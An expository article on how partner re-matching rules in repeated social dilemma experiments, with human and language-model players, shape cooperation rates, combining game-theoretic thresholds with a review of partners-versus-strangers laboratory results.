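# How partner re-matching affects measured cooperation in repeated social dilemma experiments

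## The games and the ways of pairing players

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. Experimental economists have run such games in laboratories for decades, mostly with students who play for small sums of money. More recently, researchers have run them with language-model agents. The main result is usually a cooperation rate, roughly the share of decisions that are cooperative. This rate depends on the payoffs and on who plays whom in each round. People often cooperate more when they keep the same partner than when partners change, so two experiments with identical payoffs can produce quite different rates.

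### Three games and their cooperation rates

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses these payoffs for ten-round games with language-model agents.

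Other payoffs also make a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R is the reward from joint cooperation, P is the punishment from joint defection and S is the sucker's payoff. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) use this notation in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments. Researchers often add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by steadily cooperating.

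To compare experiments, the survey rescales the payoffs so that joint cooperation is worth 1 and joint defection 0. Two numbers remain:

- g = (T − P)/(R − P) − 1, the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator;
- ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P), the loss from cooperating against a defector.

The payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1 give g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, use 3, 0, 4, 1, which halves g to 0.5 and leaves ℓ unchanged. This makes the dilemma milder. In the survey's pooled data, first-round cooperation falls as g or ℓ rises.

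Even with the payoffs settled, a "cooperation rate" can mean two things. Gao and Raffo divide cooperative decisions by all decisions over 100 rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette look mostly at the first round of each game, because their games vary in length and later choices depend on earlier ones. A group that cooperates at first but later defects will have a low rate by the first measure and a high rate by the second.

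The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n players receives an endowment of tokens and divides it between a private account and a common pot. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, give the payoff to player i as

xᵢ + α(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ),

where xᵢ is what the player keeps and each g is one player's contribution (no relation to the g above). The return α lies between 0 and 1, so a contributed token always costs its owner something, while nα exceeds 1, so the group as a whole gains from it. Take four players with 20 tokens each and α = 0.5. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 40. If nobody does, each earns 20. A lone contributor earns 10 and the other three 30 apiece. Here the cooperation rate is the share of the endowment contributed, which hides a distinction the prisoner's dilemma does not have: a rate of 50% may come from four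 players who each give half, or from two who give everything and two who give nothing.

In the donor game, only one of the two players decides. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or do nothing, and the cooperation rate is the share of donor decisions that are gifts. *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) describes a similar game that Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels ran. One randomly chosen member of each pair, the dictator, either gives the other a large payoff and gets nothing, or takes a small payoff and leaves the other with nothing. Because the recipient has no move, a gift can only be reciprocated later. The recipient may return it when the roles are reversed (direct reciprocity, responding to what a partner did to you), or someone who has learned of it may reward the giver (indirect reciprocity, responding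 to what a partner did to others).

If both players act as donors at once, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), a study of learning agents, uses this form and in effect adds c to every payoff to avoid negative values. Joint cooperation pays b, joint defection c, lone defection b + c and lone cooperation 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, these are the payoffs of Gao and Raffo. No choice of b and c yields the standard 3, 0, 5, 1 payoffs, because withholding a donation saves c whatever the partner does, whereas defecting in the standard game gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. The two games are closely related, but a cooperation rate measured in one does not automatically apply to the other.

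### Rounds and supergames

A supergame is one complete repeated game. Some supergames have a known number of rounds. In others a random draw after each round decides whether there will be another, and the chance that there will be is the continuation probability, δ. Duffy and Ochs had a computer draw a number from 1 to 100 and carried on if it was 90 or below, which makes δ = 0.9 and the expected length 1/(1 − δ) = 10 rounds. A session usually contains several supergames, because people need practice. (Some papers call a supergame a "match" or a "cycle", and "match" in particular invites confusion with the matching of players.)

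The experimenter therefore chooses how to pair players across rounds within a supergame and how to re-match them between supergames, and the two rules can differ. In *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari put people in groups of four and redrew the pairs at random every round, so members of a group met repeatedly. Between supergames, they formed new groups so that nobody shared a group with the same person twice. Both procedures can be called "strangers" matching, but only the second prevents people from meeting again.

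### Who meets whom

The pairing rule, or matching protocol, determines who plays whom in each round. The experimenter applies it within a matching group, a set of players who are paired only with each other. The group may include everyone in the room or only some of them.

A matching group of four members, A, B, C and D, can be split into pairs in only three ways. The table shows the pairings each rule can produce over three rounds.

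| Pairing rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | AB, CD | AB, CD | AB, CD |
| Temporary partnership, new draw after round 2 | AB, CD | AB, CD | AD, BC |
| Random strangers, one possible draw | AB, CD | AC, BD | AB, CD |
| Perfect strangers | AB, CD | AC, BD | AD, BC |
| Perfect strangers, turnpike version | AC, BD | AD, BC | no pairing left |
| Partner choice, one possible course | AB, CD | AC, BD | AC, BD |

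Fixed partners stay together for the whole supergame. Under random strangers matching, the experimenter redraws all the pairs after every round, so the same two players can meet again. With four players, a repeat is likely within three rounds, since the chance of avoiding one is only 2 in 9.

Under perfect-strangers matching, no two players meet twice. Four players can do this for three rounds, and a group of m players (m even) for m − 1 rounds. But a player's choice can still affect how later partners treat that player. In the table's perfect-strangers row, A might defect against B in round 1, B might respond by defecting against D in round 2, and D could then be less cooperative with A in round 3. The turnpike version prevents this by splitting the players into two equal halves, here A and B against C and D, and rotating one half past the other so that everyone meets each member of the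 opposite half once. Kamecke (1997), in *Rotations*, showed that this rotation is an efficient way to make each round a separate one-shot game for a rational player. However, it allows fewer rounds. Four players get two, and Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens (2018), in *Perfect and Imperfect Strangers in Social Dilemmas*, needed sessions of twenty people to play ten.

The Experimental Economics Center's *Students / Subjects* (2006) describes a hybrid software mode called round-robin, in which each participant meets every available opponent once before the program shuffles the order and starts again. Participants are perfect strangers only during the first pass.

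Temporary partnerships fall between fixed partners and strangers. A pair or group may stay together for a set number of rounds, or it may break up with some probability after each round. Andreoni and Croson report an experiment of the first kind by Palfrey and Prisbrey, in which even the "Partners" got new groups every ten periods.

With partner choice, either the players decide whether to keep their partners or a rule decides based on how they play. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, treats games in which a player can keep a partner or look for another as a middle case between plain repetition and reputation. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* uses fixed rules. Under "Out-for-Tat", a pair stays together if and only if both cooperate. The reverse rule keeps only pairs in which both defect, while "always stay" and "always switch"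 ignore behaviour. The last row of the table follows Out-for-Tat. In round 1, at least one player in each pair defects, so all four change partners. In round 2, A and C both cooperate and stay together. B and D split up, but the pool is so small that nobody else is free, and they are paired again.

### Re-matching and re-meeting

Two numbers describe how stable a partnership is. The re-matching rate, r, is the probability that a pair breaks up after a round and its members return to the pool. The re-meeting probability is the chance that a player faces a given current partner again in the next round, if there is one. A lower re-matching rate or a higher re-meeting probability means a more stable partnership.

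Ghidoni and colleagues use "re-matching probability" to mean the chance that two players meet again. Fixed partners therefore have a re-matching probability of 1 in their paper, but a re-matching rate, r, of 0. A reader who confuses the two terms will interpret the results backwards.

For pairs from a matching group of m players, the link takes two steps. With probability 1 − r the pair survives, and the player certainly meets the same partner. With probability r it breaks up, and the new partner is equally likely to be any of the m − 1 other members, one of whom is the old partner. So

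re-meeting probability = (1 − r) + r/(m − 1).

| Re-matching rate r | m = 4 | m = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed partners) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 (random strangers) | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The bottom row, which matters most in practice, covers designs in which the experimenter breaks up every pair after every round. Both columns count as random strangers, but a player's chance of facing the same person in the next round is one in three in the group of four and one in 23 in the group of 24. Ghidoni and colleagues used only this r = 1 case, with groups of four and six (re-meeting probabilities of 0.33 and 0.20), alongside a turnpike. The turnpike also has r = 1, but the formula no longer applies because the rule forbids repeat pairings, which makes the re-meeting probability 0.

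The formula also requires that everyone in the matching group be back in the pool for the new draw, as happens when a single random event breaks up all the pairs together. If each pair breaks up independently, fewer players are free and old partners meet again more often. With r = 0.5, the re-meeting probability then rises from 0.67 to 0.83 in a group of four, because half the time the other pair has stayed together. In a group of 24 it rises only from 0.52 to 0.55.

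Some experimenters set the re-meeting probability directly. *The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online platform where the level in a small thermometer shows participants how likely they are to face their current counterpart next round. One screenshot shows a probability of 0.6. Solving the formula for r at that probability gives 0.6 in a pool of four and about 0.42 in a pool of 24.

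In a public goods game where groups of n form at random from m players, the chance that a player is grouped with a particular co-member again is (n − 1)/(m − 1). In Croson's strangers condition, as described by Andreoni and Croson, groups of four were drawn from twelve players, so this chance was 3/11, or 0.27. Ghidoni and colleagues use the same expression but describe it as the chance of meeting at least one current co-member again. That chance is higher, about 0.66 in Croson's design.

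### What comes along with a pairing rule

Changing the pairing rule usually changes other things too. Four of them affect cooperation in their own right.

One difference between the ways of pairing players is how much they know about a partner's past. As Duffy and Ochs point out, fixed partners know all of it because they were there. Duffy and Ochs could therefore vary information only among their randomly paired players, who learned either nothing about a new partner, the average payoff in that partner's last pair, or the partner's last action.

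Experiments also differ in whether players can tell who made each choice. In *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) ran groups of four in which players saw only their own pair's choices, everybody's choices without names, or everybody's choices with names. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that by the last supergame, cooperation was significantly higher with names than in either of the other conditions. Whether players can identify each other also matters when they may meet again. In the groups of four that Bigoni and colleagues studied, players had a one-in-three chance of meeting the same person again but could not tell when they had.

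The length of the game is a third setting. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games of random length with games that had a known last round. People cooperated less when the last round was known, even when the expected length was the same. Length also interacts with pairing, because a player meets the current partner again only if the game continues and the two are paired again. With a continuation probability of δ = 0.95, the chance of meeting the same partner in the next round is 0.95 × 1/3, or about 0.32, when strangers are paired at random in a group of four, compared with 0.95 when partners are fixed.

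Experiments also differ in who the partners are. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played against robots, and first-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a much steeper increase than experiments between people would suggest. Language-model studies have even more freedom in choosing partners. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* pairs its agents either with fixed scripts, such as one that always defects, or with an identically configured copy.

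Several settings can easily change under one label, as in Gao and Raffo's comparison of a "fixed" and a "shuffled" condition. In the fixed condition, two agents with memory play each other, and each prompt lists the earlier rounds. In the shuffled condition, one agent reads in its prompt that its opponent will change, gets no opponent-specific history, and plays against an agent with no memory. The design therefore cannot show whether any difference between the two cooperation rates comes from the pairing, the missing history or the different opponent.

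## What game theory predicts when partners change

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a player who cares only about points will defect. Repetition can change that, because a defection in one round may provoke one in the next. Re-matching weakens this threat, since the next partner may be someone else. Simple algebra gives the highest rate of re-matching at which players can still sustain cooperation.

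The rescaled payoffs, which simplify the algebra, are 1 for joint cooperation, 0 for joint defection, 1 + g for a lone defector and −ℓ for a lone cooperator. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The next round takes place with probability δ, so a player who cares about expected points weights its payoff by δ.

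### Fixed partners

Suppose two fixed partners both cooperate until one of them defects, and both then defect for the rest of the supergame. Economists call this permanent retaliation the grim trigger strategy. A player who keeps cooperating expects 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 1 + g at once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore pays if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which is the same as δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

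For the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, g = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Duffy and Ochs used payoffs of 20, 0, 30 and 10, which also give g = 1, so their continuation probability of 0.9 was well above the threshold. In the game that Gao and Raffo gave their language models, g = 0.5, so the threshold is one third.

Permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment available, because a player can always secure a payoff of 0 by defecting. If it cannot sustain steady cooperation, neither can tit-for-tat or any other strategy. The threat is also credible, because once both players expect defection, neither gains by cooperating. The loss ℓ does not appear in the condition because a player who follows the strategy never ends up cooperating alone, but it becomes important when strangers have to do the punishing.

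### Pairs that break up at random

In this version of the game, each pair breaks up with probability r after every round. Its members then return to a large anonymous pool, draw new partners and start again by cooperating. Retaliation works as before, but it ends when the pair breaks up.

Write V for the value of steady cooperation, 1/(1 − δ), and W for the value of being in a pair that has turned to defection. Such a pair earns 0 in the current round. If the game goes on, the pair either survives and keeps defecting, or breaks up and releases both players to new, cooperative partners:

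W = δ[(1 − r)W + rV].

For a cooperating pair, V = 1 + δ[(1 − r)V + rV]. Subtracting one equation from the other gives V − W = 1/(1 − δ(1 − r)). A defector gains g now and loses V − W if the game continues and the pair survives, which has probability δ(1 − r). So cooperation pays if

g ≤ δ(1 − r)/(1 − δ(1 − r)), which is the same as δ(1 − r) ≥ g/(1 + g).

This is the fixed-partner condition with δ(1 − r) in place of δ. As far as the threat of retaliation goes, a breakup is as good as the end of the game. (*The Evolution of Cooperation*, a biological model from 1981, likewise assumed that pairs interact on a probabilistic basis.)

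With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, the condition requires 1 − r ≥ 0.5/0.9, so r can be at most about 0.44. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1, steady cooperators get 3 points a round. A player who defects in every round and endures each partner's retaliation until re-matched averages 2.3 points a round at r = 0.25 and 3.2 at r = 0.5.

The table gives the highest re-matching rate at which retaliation within the pair can still sustain cooperation.

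| | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| g = 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| g = 2 | none | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Lengthening the game helps less and less along each row. Even if the game never ended, r could not exceed 1/(1 + g), or 0.5 for g = 1. However long the supergame is, two players who meet must expect to play at least 1 + g rounds together, counting the current one.

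All of this assumes that players whose partner has just defected still cooperate with their next partner. If they defected against later partners instead, defection might eventually spread back to the player who started it, at least in a small enough group.

### Defection that spreads through a group

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a group can sustain cooperation even when partners change at random after every round, players cannot recognise each other, and they know only their own experience. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, describes a strategy in which each player cooperates until either player in one of their pairs defects, and from then on defects against everyone. Economists call this a contagion equilibrium because a defection would spread from pair to pair like an infection. In equilibrium the contagion never starts, because the prospect of it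 is enough to keep players cooperating.

Consider a group of four players who are randomly re-matched each round. In round 1, A defects against B while C and D cooperate with each other. A and B will both defect from then on, but C and D don't know about the defection. Round 2 has three equally likely pairings. In one, A and B meet again, so C and D meet each other and there are still two defectors. In the other two, A and B each meet a cooperator, and all four players defect from round 3. The chance that C and D are still cooperating after three re-matchings is therefore only 1 in 27.

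What does A gain from this? A gets 1 + g in round 1. With two defectors in the group, A then has a 2/3 chance of catching one more cooperator, after which everyone defects, and a 1/3 chance of earning nothing and being in the same position a round later. If v is what A expects from round 2 onwards,

v = (2/3)(1 + g) + (1/3)δv, so v = 2(1 + g)/(3 − δ).

A does better to cooperate if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1 + g + δv. With four players and g = 1, that requires δ of about 0.69 or more, compared with 0.5 for fixed partners. With six players, the threshold rises only modestly, to about 0.74, because the number of defectors can double in a round. *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) derived a general formula and found that the threshold keeps rising with group size and the temptation to defect.

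At δ = 0.9, four strangers can sustain cooperation even when every pair breaks up after every round. The limit of r = 0.44 applies to large pools where players start afresh, and neither condition holds here. A re-matching rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the matching group.

B must also be willing to pass the defection on rather than go back to cooperating. With the same payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting against a cooperator in round 2 earns B 2 extra points immediately. Cooperating would keep that player cooperative for another round, when B has a one-in-three chance of meeting them and earning 5 points instead of 1. At δ = 0.9, that chance is worth 0.9 × 4/3, or 1.2 points. If B meets A instead, cooperating earns B one point less than defecting. B does better by defecting in both cases, so the threat is credible.

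In a large group, a player who sees the first defection may do better to keep cooperating. As Pei explains, the player knows that hardly anyone else has been affected, and cooperating slows the spread while there is still a lot of cooperation to save. Kandori's theorem removes this incentive by making ℓ large, so that a player who cooperates with a defector loses a lot. Camera and Gioffré showed that ℓ = N − 2 in a group of N is large enough at any δ. For twenty players who get 3 points each from joint cooperation and 1 from joint defection, a lone cooperator would have to get −35. Smaller losses can suffice at a particular δ. Duffy and Ochs found that in their own game, with g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, contagion is an equilibrium in every even-sized group up to 30.

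In 1994 Glenn Ellison removed the need for large losses. In Pei's account, everyone sees the same random number after each round, and if it is high enough, all players return to cooperating. These amnesties weaken the deterrent against starting a wave of defection, but they also reduce the benefit of stopping one, so players who have seen a defection are more willing to spread it. Ellison set the chance of an amnesty so that a player is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting as long as everyone else cooperates. Once others have begun to defect, one more defector does less additional harm, so defecting becomes the better choice. The threat to spread defection is then credible for any g, ℓ and group size, provided δ is high enough.

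With four players, g = 1 and δ = 0.9, punishment would continue from one round to the next with probability 0.69/0.9, or about 0.76. A laboratory can easily supply the public signal. Duffy and Ochs displayed the random number that decided whether the game continued, and their players could have used it as the signal.

Ellison also showed that very patient players can sustain cooperation without a signal by treating one long game as several interleaved ones. With three interleaved games, a defection in round 1 would affect only rounds 4, 7, 10 and so on. At δ = 0.9, the next of these rounds takes place with probability 0.9³, or 0.73, so this scheme softens the punishment much as an amnesty does. Twenty strangers seem very unlikely to arrive at it without talking to each other.

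Mistakes are another difficulty, because under Kandori's strategy a single one eventually destroys all cooperation. Amnesties restore cooperation after occasional, unrelated mistakes, but they don't help against players who always defect. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied large populations in which a small fraction of players follow fixed rules of this kind, and found that contagion equilibria break down. They then let players see a few of a partner's past actions. Two observed actions are enough to make full cooperation possible again if g is less than ℓ, but it remains impossible if g is greater than ℓ. In that case, defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, so players have more reason to cooperate with partners who seem likely to defect, and habitual defectors earn more than others.

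The payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1 are on the unfavourable side, with g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The payoffs that Duffy and Ochs, Camera and Casari, and Gao and Raffo used all have g = ℓ, as does any prisoner's dilemma built from two simultaneous donations. The theorem does not cover this borderline case.

Cooperation requires a longer horizon in donor games with one decision-maker per pair. Camera and Gioffré (2022), in *Cooperation in indefinitely repeated helping games*, point out that only half the players act in each round, which slows the spread of defection. In one experiment they analyse, a gift costs the donor 6 points and gives the recipient 12. The threshold calculated from their formulas is about 0.81 for a group of four. If both players in a pair decided at once, with the same cost and benefit, g would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.69.

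The main effect of re-matching is to take away information. Duffy and Ochs note another of Kandori's results, that strangers can sustain the same payoffs as fixed partners if everyone can see who has defected, because the whole community can punish a known defector. Partial information also helps. In Camera and Gioffré's 2014 model, the threshold falls when players can see some choices made outside their own pair, even if they can't see who made them.

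### Partnerships of a fixed length

Camera and Gioffré (2024), in *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, found that when pairs stay together for a set number of rounds, longer partnerships do not always make cooperation easier.

In their model, every partnership lasts T rounds and everyone knows T. A player can directly punish a partner's defection unless it happens in round T, so the rest of the community has to deter defection in that round. This problem doesn't arise with random breakups, because nobody knows which round will be the last. At δ = 0.9 and g = 1, direct retaliation alone can sustain cooperation in pairs that break up with probability 0.25, which last four rounds on average if the game goes on, but not in pairs that last exactly four rounds.

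Camera and Gioffré's strategy combines both kinds of punishment. Suppose T = 4 and A defects against B in round 2. Both defect in rounds 3 and 4, and then the partnership ends. In every later partnership, A and B cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2. What happens next depends on the new partner:

- If the partner also defects in round 2, both return to cooperation for rounds 3 and 4.
- If the partner cooperates in round 2, both defect for the rest of the partnership, and the partner will defect in round 2 from then on.

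Defection therefore spreads through the group as before, but it is confined to one round in four. Once it has reached everyone, three quarters of all choices are still cooperative, whereas none would be under permanent retaliation.

A milder punishment deters defection less. Someone who defects in the last round of a partnership faces community punishment only once every T rounds, so the threshold for δ is the strangers' threshold raised to the power 1/T. In a group of four with g = 1, the threshold rises from 0.69 for one-round meetings to 0.83 for T = 2 and 0.91 for T = 4. At δ = 0.9, this strategy can sustain cooperation in partnerships of two or three rounds, but not four.

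Permanent retaliation deters better, so it needs less patience, but players may not want to carry it out. Imagine someone who has seen a defection and now meets a new partner for four rounds. Permanent retaliation means defecting straight away, for 1 + g and then nothing. Cooperating in the first round and defecting in the second brings 1 and then 1 + g, as long as the partner is still a cooperator. A patient player will prefer this, and the threat loses its force. Camera and Gioffré's condition for the punishment to be credible is

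δ ≤ (g + ℓ/(N − 2))/(1 + g).

Permanent retaliation therefore works only if players are patient enough to cooperate but impatient enough to punish. In the paper's main example, with twenty players, T = 4 and ℓ = 6, no value of δ meets both conditions once g exceeds about 0.32, but the milder strategy still works if players are patient enough. In a group of four with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperating requires δ of at least 0.66 and punishing requires δ of at most 0.625. Permanent retaliation therefore also fails there at every δ, while the milder strategy works when δ is at least 0.91.

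The milder strategy is therefore better when players are patient and permanent retaliation is not credible. Permanent retaliation is better when players are impatient and the temptation to defect is small. Both results depend on players being unable to leave early, and Camera and Gioffré expect that letting them leave would weaken cooperation. They had not yet tested the model in a laboratory, and it requires people to coordinate on defecting in one particular round, which is demanding.

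### A known last round

The thresholds so far assume that nobody knows when the supergame will end. If everyone knows that round 10 is the last, a self-interested player defects in round 10 because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing done in round 9 can change that, so the player defects in round 9 as well, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. The basic theory therefore predicts no cooperation when the last round is known, whether partners are fixed or change. If fixed partners still cooperate more than strangers in such a game, the basic theory cannot explain the difference.

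Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proposed an explanation for cooperation that requires only a little doubt about the other player. In their model, one player, Column, believes there is a small probability ε that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying Column's previous move. Suppose Row is in fact an ordinary self-interested player.

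If Row defects without provocation, Column's doubt disappears. Backward induction then takes over, and both defect to the end. The most Row can get this way is 1 + g. If Row imitates tit-for-tat instead, Column stays in doubt, and a Column in doubt has good reason to cooperate. Cooperating until Row defects guarantees Column an expected payoff of at least εn − ℓ over the remaining n rounds. A Row who copies Column's moves never falls more than 1 + g + ℓ behind Column. With enough rounds left, this is worth more than a single successful defection, and Row keeps up the imitation as long as more than

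(2(1 + g) + 4ℓ)/ε + 2

rounds remain.

For the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1 this comes to 6/ε + 2. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 62 rounds, so Row imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 38 rounds of a 100-round game. For a ten-round game, the formula guarantees nothing unless ε is above 0.75. Cooperation may still be possible in short games, because the bound is very loose. Kreps and colleagues give a case in which Column is certain of facing tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round, but their bound guarantees cooperation only until ten rounds from the end.

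Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so a long enough game must be almost entirely cooperative. The doubt can even be very indirect. The result still holds if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, as long as Row is not sure that Column knows.

The content of the doubt matters more. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who each suspect that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation is then possible but no longer guaranteed, and if only one player suspects this, both defect throughout. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model on people, and it appeared to predict their behaviour well. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation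 in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

Unlike backward induction, the reputation argument depends on how players are paired. Row protects a reputation with Column because Column will remember it in the next round. Under the turnpike version of perfect strangers, no later partner learns how Row behaved, directly or through others, so Row gains nothing by imitating tit-for-tat. A finite game with a little doubt should therefore produce cooperation between fixed partners until near the end, and none between self-interested strangers.

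### Why the thresholds do not predict a cooperation rate

Only the tit-for-tat version of the reputation model forces players to cooperate. In all the other settings, universal defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects everyone else to defect can do no better than defect. Self-interested players may therefore cooperate always, sometimes or never above the thresholds, but below them they cannot sustain full cooperation with the strategies in question.

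Camera and Casari see no solid foundation, in theory or in evidence, for economists' common assumption that players will settle on the most efficient equilibrium. They argue that strangers must coordinate both on cooperating and on a credible threat to back it up. Laboratory results give them some support. Contagion could have sustained cooperation in both their experiment and Duffy and Ochs's, yet cooperation among strangers was high in Camera and Casari's and nearly vanished in Duffy and Ochs's.

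Still, it is possible to say how risky cooperation is. Go back to the large pool in which pairs break up at random, and suppose a player thinks that a new partner will use permanent retaliation with probability p and will otherwise always defect. What happens in this pair has no effect on later ones, so only the payoffs within the pair matter. Retaliators who meet expect 1/(1 − δ(1 − r)) each. A retaliator who meets a defector loses ℓ once, and a defector who meets a retaliator gains 1 + g once. Starting with cooperation is worthwhile if

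p/(1 − δ(1 − r)) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

With the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1 and δ = 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile for fixed partners if each believes there is at least a 6% chance that the other is a retaliator. The required chance rises to 32% at r = 0.25 and 74% at r = 0.4, although full cooperation is an equilibrium in all three cases. If people differ in how much they trust a new partner, cooperation should fall gradually as r rises, starting well before r reaches 0.44.

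## Experiments comparing fixed partners with random strangers

Most experiments on re-matching compare fixed partners with random strangers. The reputation model of Kreps and colleagues predicts more cooperation among fixed partners in games with a known last round, but strangers cooperated more in the first public goods experiment to compare the two.

### Andreoni's experiment and Croson's replication

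Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, wanted to explain why people seldom free ride (contribute nothing) in public goods games played once, but often come close to it in repeated games. One explanation was learning, since people may learn only by playing that keeping their tokens always pays more. The other was strategy, since people may understand this from the start but contribute early on so that others keep contributing, then stop as the end approaches.

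Random re-matching can separate the effects of learning and strategy. Strangers have as much chance to learn as partners do, but less reason to influence people who will mostly be in other groups next round. If strategy matters, partners should contribute more than strangers.

Andreoni and Croson describe an experiment in which people played in groups of five for ten rounds, and every token in the common pot paid each member half a token. In each run, 20 strangers formed new groups after every round, while 15 partners in the next room stayed in three fixed groups. The two runs included 70 people in total. The strangers contributed significantly more than the partners.

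Croson repeated the experiment in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), with the same return and the same ten rounds but groups of four. There were six groups of partners and two pools of twelve strangers. This time the partners contributed significantly more than the strangers.

The evidence for both results is weaker than the word "significantly" suggests. Keser and van Winden (2000), in *Conditional Cooperation and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, point out that a session of strangers yields only one independent observation, because one player's choice can indirectly influence everyone else in the pool. By this count, Andreoni and Croson each had two observations of strangers and six of partners. With so few observations, a standard rank test cannot reach the 5% level. Even if all six partner groups contributed more than both pools of strangers, the two-sided p-value would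 be 2/28, or 0.07, the smallest possible.

### The surprise restart

Both experimenters also made a surprise announcement after round 10 that the game would start again. The announcement affected contributions in both experiments, far more among partners than among strangers. If contributions had fallen only because people had learned that free riding pays, it should have had no effect, since people would hardly forget that lesson in a minute.

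Andreoni's evidence from the restart is thin. He restarted the game only in the second run, with three groups of partners and one pool of strangers, and stopped after three rounds because the budget ran out. Croson's restart lasted a full ten rounds and gave the same result. Croson concluded that the data were compatible with strategic play but not with simple learning.

A later experiment by Andreoni, published in 1995, suggests why people might try again. It used only strangers and paid some of them according to how their scores ranked against other players'. Since joint cooperation cannot improve a player's rank, any contributions in that condition had to come from confusion. By comparing this condition with the ordinary game, Andreoni attributed at least a third of all cooperation to confusion and at least 43% to a taste for cooperating. Many players understood that free riding was profitable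 long before they started doing it. They first tried to get others to cooperate, and gave up when that failed.

People who gave up for this reason have grounds to try again after a restart. Partners have more grounds than strangers, because the people they hope to win over will still be in their group in the next round.

### Are strangers simply more erratic?

Andreoni and Croson (2008) reviewed 13 comparisons from nine papers. Strangers contributed more in four of them, partners contributed more in five, and the other four found no difference. This tally counts every comparison equally, whatever its size, and "no difference" may only mean that too few people took part to detect one. The comparisons are also not independent, since four of them, from the United States, Spain, Japan and the Netherlands, come from the same paper.

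The review's preferred explanation is that re-matching makes people's choices more variable without changing their preferences. The main evidence is an experiment with 48 economics students in Barcelona, reported in Palfrey and Prisbrey's *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (1996). In a standard public goods game, a selfish player should contribute nothing, so any mistake that player makes looks like generosity. Palfrey and Prisbrey changed the incentives so that players could mistakenly contribute too little as well as too much.

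Each student received nine tokens a round. A token's private value changed randomly from round to round, between 1 and 20 points. A contributed token earned every member of the group, including the contributor, 6 points in some games and 10 in others. When it gave each member 6 points, a selfish player should contribute a token worth 4 and keep one worth 15. A player who enjoys giving for its own sake might also contribute tokens worth 7 or 8. Palfrey and Prisbrey could therefore estimate the private value at which each student stopped contributing, and count the choices that did not fit that cutoff.

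Partners and strangers turned out to have the same cutoffs. The only difference was that the strangers' choices were slightly more random.

Strangers' more erratic play could explain Andreoni's result. If most players intend to contribute little, random deviations raise the average because contributions can't fall below zero, so more erratic players look more generous. But this makes Croson's result harder to explain, since the strangers there should also have looked more generous. Andreoni and Croson argue instead that mixed results are unsurprising when strangers are more variable. With only two pools of strangers per experiment, chance may well have reversed some of the results.

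It is much less plausible for Keser and van Winden's experiment, which had six pools of 20 strangers and ten groups of four partners. Each player had 10 tokens a round for 25 rounds, and the return was again 0.5. Partners contributed 4.53 tokens on average and strangers 1.90, which gives cooperation rates of 45% and 19%. Partners contributed more in every round, and the difference was already significant in the first, before anyone had seen what the others contributed.

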